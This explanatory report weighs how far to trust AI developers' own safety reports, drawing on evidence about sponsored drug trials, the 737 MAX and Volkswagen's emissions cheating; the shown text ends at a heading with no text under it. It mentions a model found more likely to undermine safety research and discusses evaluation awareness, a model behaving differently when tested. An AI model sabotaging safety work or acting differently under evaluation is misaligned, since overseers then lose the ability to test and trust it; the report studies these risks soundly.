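# Evidence from drugs, aircraft and cars on how far to trust AI developers' safety reports

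## Company safety reports and what a track record can say about them

Companies that develop artificial intelligence test their own models for dangerous abilities and behavior, and publish reports on the tests, usually when a model goes on sale. Regulators, customers and the public read these reports to learn whether a model is safe, and most of them cannot repeat the tests. Makers of drugs, aircraft and cars have reported on their own products for much longer, and researchers, accident investigators and prosecutors have compared some of those reports with what the products did. Their findings offer some evidence on how far to trust a company's report on its own product, though applying that evidence to AI requires care.

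Outsiders had trouble checking the test results that Anthropic recently published for two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or private methods, others on very large computing budgets or on settings that customers cannot use. Anthropic did not release Mythos 5 to the public, which ruled out independent evaluation, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. (The UK AI Security Institute did test the model, but readers learned of its findings from Anthropic's own document.) Fable 5 was on sale, but its safeguards complicated testing. When a question set one off, the model refused,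 and the tester had to either score a failure or pass the question to an older model. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis recorded a switch to the older model on roughly 8 percent of its tasks.

Simula examined a system card, a document in which an AI developer reports its tests of a model, usually at release. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lists its cards on a public page, *Deployment safety*, with addenda for models it has since updated. A self-report is a statement about a product's safety or performance by the company selling it, or by people whom the company pays or employs. System cards are self-reports, and so is a drug maker's account of its own trial. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models and the systems that run on them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes those whose performance is no more than a year behind the best.

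More openness would help, but only up to a point. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company withholds some safety information because it would be useful to malicious actors, and some, such as details of training, because it is commercially sensitive. Brundage and colleagues accept that many such details are legitimately confidential, but still think outsiders are right to distrust companies that check "their own homework". Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, go further and call it "difficult or impossible" for outsiders to assess whether the safety measures developers report reduce the main risks.

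### How far a report should move belief

Someone who cannot check a claim can still ask how similar claims turned out. For example, a homeowner whose builder promises to finish by June can ask how often builders finish on time. Her reference class is the set of past cases she thinks are similar enough to hers to base her expectations on. Her answer will depend on whether she looks at all builders, kitchen builders or this one builder. A narrower class resembles the new case more closely but contains fewer cases. For frontier AI, the narrowest class is past safety reports on frontier models whose accuracy someone later determined. That class still has very few cases, so this report looks at older industries.

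The probability that a person gives to a claim before looking at the evidence particular to it is the prior. The strength of that evidence is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the report is if the product is safe than if it is not. With the prior in the form of odds (a probability of 75 percent is odds of 3 to 1), one multiplication gives the odds after reading the report, or posterior odds:

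posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prior odds of a model being safe are 3 to 1, and that its developer would publish a reassuring report on 90 of every 100 safe models and on 45 of every 100 unsafe ones. The likelihood ratio is 90/45, or 2, and the sum is:

3 × 2 = 6, or odds of 6 to 1, a probability of about 86 percent

Most of the argument about company reports is about the 45. A company with a safe product will nearly always report that it is safe, so an outsider needs to know how often a company with an unsafe product would report the same thing. If it would do so just as often, the ratio is 1 and the report is worthless as evidence, however thorough it looks. Such a report leaves the odds at 3 to 1, where they started. It is not evidence of danger either, and a reader who takes a company's interest in the answer as proof that the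 answer is wrong is also mistaken.

The rule also applies to one claim at a time, and "the model is safe" usually combines several. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight numbered claims in its chapter on misalignment (models acting on aims that their developers did not intend). One is that models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities. Another is only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from one kind of hidden misalignment. A reader could reasonably believe some of the eight and not others.

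### Who tests and who approves

How easily an unsafe product can get a reassuring report depends a good deal on who does which part of the safety work. The table shows a much simplified version of the usual arrangement in the United States.

| | Drugs | Aircraft | Car emissions | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who designs the test? | The maker, often after consulting the regulator | The maker, to show that it meets the regulator's rules | The regulator | The developer |
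| Who runs it? | Doctors and contractors whom the maker pays | Mostly the maker | Mostly the maker; the regulator retests some cars | The developer, with some outside evaluators |
| Who sees the raw data? | The maker and the regulator | The maker and, on audit, the regulator | The maker, and the regulator for its own retests | The developer; a few outside evaluators see part |
| Who decides on approval? | The regulator | The regulator, which leaves many findings to the maker's employees | The regulator | The developer |
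| Who can repeat the test? | Other researchers, at great cost | In practice, the maker and the regulator | Anyone with the car and the equipment | Outsiders in part, if the model is on sale |

Companies in all these industries normally test their own products. Frontier AI is unusual because the company that runs the tests also decides whether the product is ready. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) lists readiness to deploy among the decisions the company bases on its own safety tests. The drug industry once worked more like this. Brundage and colleagues recount that American law required approval before sale only after a medicine containing sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937.

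Governments have begun to oversee AI, but without approving models before release. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, leaves companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies powers to verify it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as an attempt to produce evidence for later policy. In September 2026 the heads of the large AI companies signed an accord at the White House, agreeing to work with "independent auditors" on whether AI systems work as their designers intended (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The accord creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). The American government can also stop a model outright. When it issued an emergency export order that barred foreigners from Fable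 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic shut both down for every user to comply. But that order was made on national security grounds when the models were already in use, which is very different from a regulator reading the test data before a product goes on sale.

The entry on raw data is changing fastest. Some AI companies now host embedded assessors, outside evaluators who have continuing access inside the company under an agreement with it. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluation group, were working with "employee-like access" to the company. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of OpenAI's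 assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that assessors may ask to speak to more of its staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

Even invited evaluators still find it hard to repeat a developer's tests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that until recently outsiders often got only the final version of a model, shortly before release, and so missed what happened while the company was using earlier versions internally. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' written safety policies, gave OpenAI's policy 25 percent for third-party replication. The policy provided for outside evaluation when OpenAI itself judged that a release warranted deeper testing, but it did not explicitly promise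 that anyone would replicate the company's results.

### How a report can mislead

A company's safety report can be misleading because the company reports results selectively, because the people making the judgments answer to the company, or because the product behaves differently in tests than in use. Each of these problems makes it easier for a bad product to get a good report, and each needs a different remedy.

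Selective reporting means publishing favorable results more often, or more prominently, than unfavorable ones. Every sentence in a selective report may be true. The practice has been measured best in sponsored trials, the clinical trials that a tested product's maker funds or runs. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), which defends a fuller form of disclosure, acknowledges that AI developers have the same motive. A developer can publish an unfavorable finding and still report selectively by giving it less prominence. In the UK institute's tests, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research, meaning to work against attempts to test and evaluate its own behavior. Anthropic published this finding, but Simula's researchers objected that it stood beneath a reassuring headline, and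 called this the clearest sign of a model "being presented better than the evidence shows".

Much of safety work relies on judgment rather than measurement. Someone has to decide whether a hazard is serious or whether the evidence is enough, and the company waiting for the answer may pay that person's salary or award their next contract. Boeing employees made many such decisions about the 737 MAX on the US regulator's behalf. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams at AI companies to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a release stays on schedule.

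Outside reviewers can have this problem too. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. Still, when a company holds a veto, the public sees only the reviews it allowed, so a run of favorable ones is weaker evidence than it seems. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators who keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company, and receive payment that does not depend on what they find.

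A safety report could be wrong even if the company published everything and honest outsiders judged it, because the product might behave differently in the test than in use. Volkswagen wrote software to make its diesel cars do this. An AI model could do it without anyone intending it. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Repeating the same test more carefully doesn't solve this problem, because a bad model that recognizes the test every time will keep passing it.

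Volkswagen lied, but most misleading reports probably involve no lie, in the sense of a statement the writer believes is false. An engineer who wants the product to ship, and whose colleagues want the same, can sincerely talk herself out of a doubt. Brundage and colleagues cite research on "groupthink", in which members of close teams keep doubts to themselves and explain warnings away together. Whether the writer is lying or sincere hardly affects the arithmetic, since an unsafe product gets a reassuring report either way, but it matters a great deal for choosing a remedy. The threat of prosecution may stop a liar but does little to deter someone who believes what she writes. Giving outsiders access to the data works well against sincere error, but less well against a company that is prepared to falsify what it hands over. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance,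 and auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. They do not think the top two levels are feasible yet.

A false report also differs from a true report of an inadequate test. Anthropic says that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on "a set of evals someone built". The company can report that score accurately even if the evals are poor. METR (2026) found a little of both problems in a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that the company's models carried a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. Anthropic relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, and its summary made a small false statement by counting one missing answer as a "no". The larger problem was that the survey had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse to show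 much about the risk, even with every answer counted correctly.

METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, based on its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. In terms of the odds rule, the report had a likelihood ratio not far from 1. Reviewers can also accept a conclusion while doubting a claim used to reach it. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, the reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

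### Three unequal kinds of record

The records from drugs, aircraft and cars contain different kinds of information. For drugs, researchers have collected large numbers of trials and measured how often the sponsored ones came out in the sponsor's favor, compared with the rest. Even this rate is not quite the number needed for the odds rule, because a trial that favors the sponsor may also be right.

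Investigators of the two 737 MAX crashes could reconstruct who knew what and who decided what, in more detail than any survey of trials can provide. They had no reason to look as closely at aircraft that were approved under similar arrangements and flew safely, so the case shows how delegated judgment can fail but not how often it does.

The Volkswagen fraud proves that a large manufacturer could cheat a regulator's own test for years. But nobody can work out from the detected frauds how many went undetected, and a company that cheats has every reason to hide it. Of the three records, then, only the one from drugs can help replace the invented 45 with a real figure. The Boeing and Volkswagen cases show what kinds of failure that figure has to cover.

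## How often sponsored drug trials favor the sponsor

Since the mid-1990s, researchers have published hundreds of studies comparing company-funded clinical trials with other trials. The summary people usually cite is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) by Cochrane, an international organization that reviews medical evidence. It covers 75 papers on drugs and medical devices. Together the papers compared more than 8,000 trials, according to Sismondo's *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (2021).

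The reviewers found that sponsored studies had favorable efficacy results, meaning that the product worked, 1.27 times as often as other studies. This number is called a risk ratio. If 50 of every 100 other studies favored a drug, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, ran from 1.17 to 1.37, or between 58 and 69 sponsored studies in the same example.

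A trial's conclusion is its authors' interpretation of the results, meaning what happened to the patients. Sponsored studies reached favorable conclusions 1.34 times as often as other studies (1.19 to 1.51), and their conclusions matched their results 0.83 times as often. If conclusions matched results in 90 of every 100 independent studies, they would match in about 75 of every 100 sponsored ones. *Association of funding and conclusions in randomized drug trials* (Als-Nielsen, Chen and colleagues, 2003) had already found that trials with for-profit funding were much more likely to recommend the new drug as the treatment of choice. Neither the size of the drug's effect nor its side effects seemed to explain the difference.

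Cochrane's reviewers found no sign that sponsored trials are sloppier than independent ones. The two did about equally well on standard quality checks, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, kept track of patients who dropped out, and avoided reporting outcomes selectively. Sponsored trials did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. The reviewers concluded that there is an industry bias that the standard checks cannot explain. So a reader who checks a sponsored trial's methods will usually find nothing wrong, but that is only weak evidence that its results are unbiased.

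These findings are about whether products work, and there is far less evidence on whether they are safe. The risk ratio for favorable results on harms was 1.37, higher than the figure for efficacy, but it came from only four papers and its confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93. Sponsored studies might report reassuring results on harms anywhere from a third less often than other studies to nearly three times as often. The reviewers graded this evidence as very low in quality, compared with moderate for the efficacy results and low for the conclusions. The harms figure is therefore too uncertain to show whether sponsors report side effects fairly. The claims that matter most in an AI developer's system card are about safety, so medicine's best-established number, which is about efficacy, may not apply to them.

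Individual surveys vary more than the pooled figures suggest. *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored* (Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues, 2015) covers trials from 2011 that compared one active treatment with another. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* compares trials funded only by companies with trials that had mixed funding. *Conclusions of clinical trials assessing monoclonal antibodies and sponsored by pharmaceutical industry* (2024) divides 82 sponsored trials by whether the funder held rights over data and publication. *Outcomes, Interventions and Funding in Randomised Research Published in High-Impact Journals* (2018) compares trials that had some industry funding with trials that had none.

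| Survey | Favorable with more company involvement | Favorable with less or none |
|---|---|---|
| Head-to-head trials, 2011 | 82% | 63% |
| Most cited trials, 2019–2022 | 92% | 80% |
| Antibody trials | 81% | 63% |
| Trials in high-impact journals | 44% | 41% |

The survey of high-impact journals found a gap between industry trials and others so small that chance could easily explain it. It counted a trial as successful only if the treatment showed a benefit on the primary outcome, whereas Flacco and colleagues counted a trial as favorable if the new treatment succeeded on any one of the trial's main outcomes. The stricter definition may leave less room for a sponsor's influence. But drugs made up 77 percent of the treatments in the survey's industry trials and 44 percent in the others, so the comparison cannot tell us much about the effect of industry funding.

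In at least one field, studies without industry sponsors reported larger effects than sponsored ones. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* (2014) covers early research on cholesterol drugs, before trials in patients. Only three of the studies in its more detailed breakdown had purely industrial funding. Still, scientists outside industry also have reasons to want a striking result.

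### The same drugs under different funders

None of these comparisons shows that a sponsored trial deserves less belief, because the two groups of trials differ in other ways besides who paid, a problem statisticians call confounding. A late-stage trial costs $35 million on average, and a company decides to pay for one after seeing how the drug did in earlier tests. Companies may choose well, in which case sponsored trials would succeed more often because their drugs are better, and readers would be wrong to discount them. Companies may also ask easier questions, for instance by testing a new drug against a weak rival.

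In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) found that companies fund trials of more effective drugs and pick worse drugs to compare them with. She then asked whether a gap in reported efficacy would remain when trials compared the same two drugs and only the funder differed.

Psychiatric drugs allow this comparison because different parties have often run head-to-head trials of the same drugs. The drug company Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993, and over the next decade and a half it alone funded 14 trials comparing Effexor with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor was more effective in 12 of them. Three more trials had other funding, and Effexor was more effective in one of those.

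The result from seventeen trials of one pair of drugs could be due to chance, so Oostrom assembled 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. In all of them, patients were randomly assigned to treatments, and neither they nor their doctors knew which treatment each patient was getting. She counted a drug as sponsored if its maker or marketer had funded the trial, employed one of the authors or had certain other ties to it. For each combination of drugs tested against each other, she compared how much better a drug did than its rival in trials where it was sponsored and in trials where it wasn't.

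In trials of the antidepressant paroxetine that its maker sponsored, for example, 47 percent of patients on the drug responded to treatment, meaning that their depression score fell by at least half. So did 31 percent of patients on a placebo, a lead of 16 percentage points for paroxetine. In the unsponsored trials the figures were 25 percent and 23 percent, a lead of 2 points. The difference between the two leads, 14 points, is the estimated effect of sponsorship when paroxetine is compared with a placebo. Comparing only paroxetine's response rates would overstate the effect, because patients on placebo also did better in the sponsored trials.

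Oostrom combined the comparisons in a regression. Simplified, it looks like this:

reported efficacy = β × sponsored + usual result for this drug in this pair + controls + error

"Sponsored" is 1 if the drug's own maker was involved and 0 if not, so β is the extra efficacy associated with sponsorship. Oostrom estimated β at 0.17 standard deviations. That is about half of the 0.35 standard deviations by which the average drug outperformed the placebo or the least effective drug in its trial.

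A standard deviation here measures how much results vary between groups of patients in trials, not between individual patients, and the effect is medically modest. When Oostrom analyzed the percentage by which patients' symptom scores fell, the average lead was about 5 points, and sponsorship added about 2. But small differences often determine which drug does best in a trial. A sponsored drug was 28 percentage points more likely to be the most effective in its trial, on a base of 39 percent, and 10 points more likely to show a statistically significant advantage, on a base of 24 percent.

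The estimate has some weak points. Antidepressants account for most of it, and for antipsychotics alone it was 0.09, which is not clearly different from zero. When Oostrom gave larger trials more weight, the overall figure fell to 0.10. Luck could also explain some of the effect, because a drug that happens to do well in early trials, which its maker usually pays for, gets approved and then performs closer to average in later ones. However, the figure was still 0.145 when she kept only trials from after approval. The 
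result may also not apply to other kinds of drugs, because a psychiatrist or psychologist scores psychiatric patients by observation, which leaves more room for judgment than a laboratory test does.

Oostrom found little sign that sponsors had rigged the design of their trials. Sponsored and unsponsored trials of the same drugs used similar doses, ran for similar lengths of time and enrolled similarly ill patients, and adjusting for such features left the estimate at 0.16. She could not observe some features, such as how closely doctors monitored the patients. The choice of which trials to publish explained much more. A sponsored drug's trial was more likely to be published if the drug did well, and this pattern was far weaker for drugs without a sponsor.

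The share of the sponsorship effect that comes from unpublished trials depends on how many of them exist. Oostrom had data on 77, and including them cut the effect by 20 percent. Many more must exist, because her sample contained results for only about one in four (23 percent) of the 163 suitable antidepressant trials that researchers registered between 2006 and 2010. When she assumed that each unpublished trial she knew of stood for four, the effect fell by about half. When she assumed that every trial in her sample stood for four, and that the missing trials had results like those of the known unpublished ones, it fell by about 90 percent. She calls this a back-of-the-envelope exercise, and the margins of error are large. If the higher figures are right, the published trials as a group would mislead even if most sponsored trials were individually accurate.

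This would also explain why the effect of sponsorship shrank when the rules on publication changed. From July 2005, a group of leading medical journals refused to publish new trials unless researchers had registered them before enrolling patients. A company can still withhold the results of a registered trial, but outsiders can see that the trial took place. The effect of sponsorship was 0.22 in trials published before this change and about 0.07 in those published afterward. It was close to zero among preregistered trials, but these made up only 12 percent of the sample and the evidence for a difference was weaker. Registration may not be the only cause, because attitudes to openness were also changing and a 2007 American law required companies to report results. Either way, the size of the bias seems to depend on the rules companies work under, so a figure from the 1990s may overstate the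 bias in a trial today.

### Smaller estimates from matched trials

*Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) reports a less alarming number. It combined eight earlier studies, which included a total of 2,725 trials of many kinds of treatment. Each study grouped trials that addressed much the same medical question, then compared commercial with noncommercial trials within each group.

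In a single trial, an odds ratio below 1 means that the treatment lowered the odds of a bad outcome. The researchers divided the odds ratio from commercial trials by the one from noncommercial trials. The result would be 1 if funding made no difference, and less than 1 if the commercial trials showed larger benefits. The pooled ratio was 0.95, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.06, so the researchers could not rule out that funding had no effect.

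That average combines two kinds of study. Those that considered only who paid for a trial gave a ratio of 1.06 (0.95 to 1.17), which shows no clear exaggeration and, if anything, the opposite. Those that considered whether the funder could influence the trial gave a ratio of 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97), an average exaggeration of 12 percent. Nejstgaard and colleagues had planned this split in advance, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance, but they still called for confirmation because their results did not fit earlier work.

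The split is plausible because a company that supplies free pills to a university's trial has much less say in what the public reads than one that analyzes the data and decides whether to publish. The survey of antibody trials in the table also fits this, though it is small and did not compare otherwise similar trials. Current guidance for researchers also treats funding and control separately. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) calls for trial plans to state who is funding the trial and, as a separate item, to describe the funder's role in design, conduct, analysis and reporting, including any authority over them.

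A bigger project called COMFIT may eventually give a firmer answer. At a congress in 2022, Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues presented *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, which described the project's database of 4,936 trials from 17 studies. Of those trials, 35 percent did not report their funding. An early analysis of the largest study gave a ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96). The researchers called this result preliminary and said it was not from their primary analysis. They seem not to have published the primary analysis as of late 2026.

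Cochrane's ratio of 1.27 compares how often trials came out favorably, while the matched studies' ratios of 0.88 and 0.90, which look much milder, compare how large the benefit was. Suppose a drug must lead by 5 points to count as a success, and many trials end up at 4. Adding one point to each hardly changes the size of the effect, but it turns all of those trials into successes.

Matching also excludes from the analysis some of the ways a company can get a good result. If all the trials in a group compare the drug with the same weak rival, the analysis can't measure the effect of choosing that rival. That is fair when asking whether company money distorts a given test, but incomplete when asking whether a company's favorable report should make us think well of its drug.

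The COMFIT researchers also removed groups in which every trial had the same type of funding, so they would miss differences between trials funded by competing companies. Oostrom found an effect of 0.16 when she compared industry trials with unsponsored ones, and 0.25 when she compared industry-funded trials that differed in which company was involved. One would expect a larger effect between companies, because each company wants its own drug to win, while a public funder has no favorite.

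A 12 percent exaggeration matters most when the true effect is modest. If a treatment has an odds ratio of 0.80 in noncommercial trials, it cuts the odds of a bad outcome by 20 percent. Multiplying 0.80 by 0.88 gives 0.70, so the treatment now seems to cut the odds by 30 percent. The apparent benefit has grown by half, which is roughly what Oostrom found for psychiatric drugs. For a very strong treatment with an odds ratio of 0.30, the same exaggeration turns a 70 percent reduction into a 74 percent one, which would not change anyone's choice.

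### Trials that almost always succeed

Flacco and colleagues found the most lopsided result. In their sample, 55 of the 57 industry-funded trials that used a noninferiority or equivalence design favored the sponsor.

In an ordinary superiority trial, the new drug has to beat the old one. In a noninferiority trial, it only has to be not much worse, within a margin the researchers set in advance. Say the standard drug cures 80 percent of patients and the margin is 10 points. The new drug succeeds if the data rule out a cure rate more than 10 points lower. An equivalence trial sets a limit in both directions. These designs are useful because a drug that works about as well as the old one may be cheaper or have fewer side effects, but they are also easier to pass. In the whole sample, 88 percent of noninferiority and equivalence trials were favorable, against 68 percent of superiority trials.

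Industry funding seems to matter even within this design. Of the 28 non-industry trials, 20 were favorable, or 71 percent. Across all designs, Flacco and colleagues estimated that industry funding multiplied the odds of a favorable result by 2.8. Most of the difference between that figure and Cochrane's 1.27 comes from comparing an odds ratio with a risk ratio. Dividing the 82 percent in the table by the 63 percent gives a risk ratio of about 1.3. Odds ratios are well above risk ratios when the outcome is common, and headlines about sponsored research often omit which of the two is being reported.

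We can't tell from a success rate of 55 in 57 how well the trials caught bad drugs, because we don't know how many of the drugs were bad. If 14 of them really were worse than the margin allowed, at least 12 of those must have passed, since only two drugs failed. A favorable report would then be almost worthless as evidence. But if the two that failed were the only bad ones, the trials made no mistakes. This second case is plausible because companies have usually tested a drug in smaller trials before they compare it with a rival.

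Flacco and colleagues offered four possible explanations for the high rate: better-run trials, careful choice of which trials to fund, designs that make success likely, and unpublished failures. They thought it impossible to say how much each contributed. Trials in which two rival companies pay to compare their own drugs might help, since each would watch the other for tricks, but only 3 of the 319 trials in the sample were of this kind.

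### Whether funding is a bias at all

Roig-Loscertales (2026) argues in *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?* that researchers should drop the idea of funding bias. He works on the philosophy of science at the Spanish university UNED and discloses that he has also worked in the drug industry.

He starts with Cochrane's own handbook, which defines bias as a systematic error, meaning that researchers who repeated the study many times would get the wrong answer on average. He concludes that nobody should call something a source of bias without identifying how it causes the error, ruling out other explanations and showing that it distorts results. Letting doctors choose which patients get the new drug meets this standard, because they may choose healthier patients, and researchers have shown that such trials can exaggerate benefits. He says company funding does not meet it. Critics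 have proposed many ways that funding could cause bias, but he considers many of these to be legitimate decisions. For example, a company that tests its drug against a weak rival may get a correct answer to a question that doctors don't much care about. The company also needs a regulator's permission to run the trial, so it cannot design the trial however it likes.

The criticism is partly right, since someone who knows only that industry paid for a trial cannot tell what went wrong in it or how to fix it. De Melo-Martín made a similar point in *The commercialization of the biomedical sciences* (2019), arguing that whatever harms industry research can harm any other research too. Even Lisa Bero, who worked on the Cochrane review, accepts part of the criticism. She said at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research*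 (2023) that such comparisons show that funding bias exists but not how it arises.

Roig-Loscertales is less convincing when he turns to evidence. He says repeating a company's trial with public money would be a good test, and he offers one example, the eye drug ranibizumab. In the two company trials that won its approval, patients' sight improved by an average of 7.2 and 11.3 letters. In a later publicly funded trial, patients who would have qualified for those trials improved by 9.8 and 10.8 letters, respectively. The company had not exaggerated, so he concludes that there was no funding bias.

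He may well be right about ranibizumab, but a risk ratio of 1.27 is consistent with many sponsored trials being accurate. His figures also show only how much patients on the drug improved, while a sponsor would want to inflate how much more they improved than patients without it. And he started from two successful published trials. Checking published trials won't reveal the problem if it is mostly in the trials that companies don't publish, as Oostrom's results suggest.

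Oostrom in effect ran the test Roig-Loscertales asks for, on dozens of drug combinations, though he does not cite her. In most of them, the drug did better when its own maker was involved: in four of the five comparisons with a placebo, 18 of the 25 between antidepressants and nine of the 12 between antipsychotics. She also identified a likely mechanism. Roig-Loscertales could reasonably answer that this mechanism is already called publication bias and that funding only triggers it, but the dispute would then be about words. Other philosophers also define bias differently. *Biases in Scientific Inquiry* (Shaw, Fernández Pinto and Wilholt, 2026) lists five criteria that researchers use to tell biases apart, only one of which is mechanism. Reutlinger (2020), in *What is epistemically wrong with research affected by sponsorship bias?*, requires only a financially interested sponsor and a result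 that is significantly and systematically wrong.

For someone deciding how far to believe a report, the reason sponsored trials favor the sponsor matters less than Roig-Loscertales suggests. A doctor reading a published trial can see who paid for it but usually cannot see the trials that went unpublished, so the funder's name is a useful warning sign even if the money distorted nothing. The reason does matter when choosing a remedy, because better blinding would not help with unpublished trials, and a trial register would not stop a company from testing its drug against a weak competitor.

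## How unfavorable drug results and harms go missing

Before a drug trial starts, the researchers write a protocol that states which patients they will recruit, which treatments they will compare and which result (the primary outcome) they will judge the drug by. During the trial, doctors record what happens to each patient on case report forms. The company then analyzes the data and writes regulators a clinical study report that can run to a thousand pages. Someone may then condense all of this into a short journal article, which is usually the only account that practicing doctors read.

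An unfavorable result can go missing at any of these steps. In the simplest case, nobody publishes the trial. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* describes an early trial of a drug for irregular heartbeat, in which nine patients died on the drug and one on placebo. The researchers did not publish it at the time, and doctors went on prescribing similar drugs in the 1980s.

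Researchers can also publish a trial but change its main outcome. Suppose the protocol of an antidepressant trial names a depression score as the primary outcome. The drug fails on that score, but patients who took it slept better. An article that opens with the sleep results and mentions the score on its fifth page, or not at all, makes the trial look like a success. Something will nearly always be available to put first. If researchers measure 20 unrelated outcomes of a useless drug, and each has a 5 percent chance of looking significant by luck, the chance that at least one does is:

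1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64, or 64 percent

Unfavorable results can also go missing when an article reports only the early part of a trial. *Reporting bias in medical research* (2010), a review by McGauran and colleagues, describes an article that reported fewer ulcers after six months with the painkiller celecoxib than with other painkillers. The article's authors already had the data for the full twelve months, which showed no advantage for celecoxib.

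Harms are especially easy to leave out because they are seldom a trial's primary outcome. An article can omit a side effect, or group it with milder ones, and still report the drug's benefits accurately. Even when an article gives all the results, its conclusion may be more favorable than they justify. Cochrane's reviewers found this to be more common in sponsored studies.

### Comparing journals with the regulator's files

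Outsiders could not measure most of these losses if the company held the only full record. But a company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in its application, and specify in advance how it will analyze the data. Afterward it must report the results of that analysis and submit the raw data, which the FDA's statisticians check. The FDA therefore knows about failed trials and changed outcomes that a doctor may never hear of. Researchers can get its reviews of approved drugs from its website or through freedom of information requests, and compare them with the journal articles.

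*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) did this for 12 antidepressants. An update with the same title (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) did the same for four newer ones. All the trials compared a drug with a placebo.

| | Older drugs (approved 1987–2004) | Newer drugs (approved 2008–2013) |
|---|---|---|
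| Trials in FDA files | 74 | 30 |
| Positive, according to the FDA | 38 | 15 |
| – published as positive | 37 | 15 |
| – not published | 1 | 0 |
| Negative or questionable, according to the FDA | 36 | 15 |
| – published as such | 3 | 7 |
| – published as positive | 11 | 2 |
| – not published | 22 | 6 |
| Effect size in FDA files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

For the older drugs, 94 percent of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA judged only 51 percent of all the trials positive. Journals presented 11 trials as positive contrary to the FDA's judgment. In each of them, the drug had failed on the trial's primary outcome, and the article presented another result as the main one. Nine of these articles omitted the primary result that the FDA had on file, and the other two gave it less prominence.

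The effect size in the table is the average difference between patients on the drug and patients on placebo, divided by the standard deviation. That standard deviation measures variation among individual patients, so the figures are not comparable with Oostrom's. The older drugs looked about a third more effective in journals than in the FDA's files. Each of the 12 drugs looked better in print, by 11 to 69 percent.

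These counts give a real example of the likelihood ratio. Positive trials led to favorable articles 97 percent of the time (37 of 38), and trials that were not positive did so 31 percent of the time (11 of 36), a ratio of about 3.2. A doctor who read a single favorable article could reasonably conclude that the trial had probably gone well, since the FDA agreed with 37 of the 48 favorable articles. But a doctor who read every article would have counted 48 successes and three failures, when in fact 38 trials were positive and 36 were not. Selective reporting distorted the overall picture far more than it distorted the typical article. Anyone who knew that a trial existed could also learn something from the lack of an article, because 22 of the 23 unpublished trials were not positive.

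This evidence concerns whether articles matched their trials. It does not establish whether the drugs were worth taking, and the FDA's files also showed some effect for most of these antidepressants.

Turner and his coauthors could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the articles or journals had rejected them. Journals are less likely to be the main cause. Editors who preferred favorable results would have preferred them no matter who paid for the trial, but Oostrom found a bias toward publishing favorable results mainly for sponsored drugs.

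### Some improvement in newer trials

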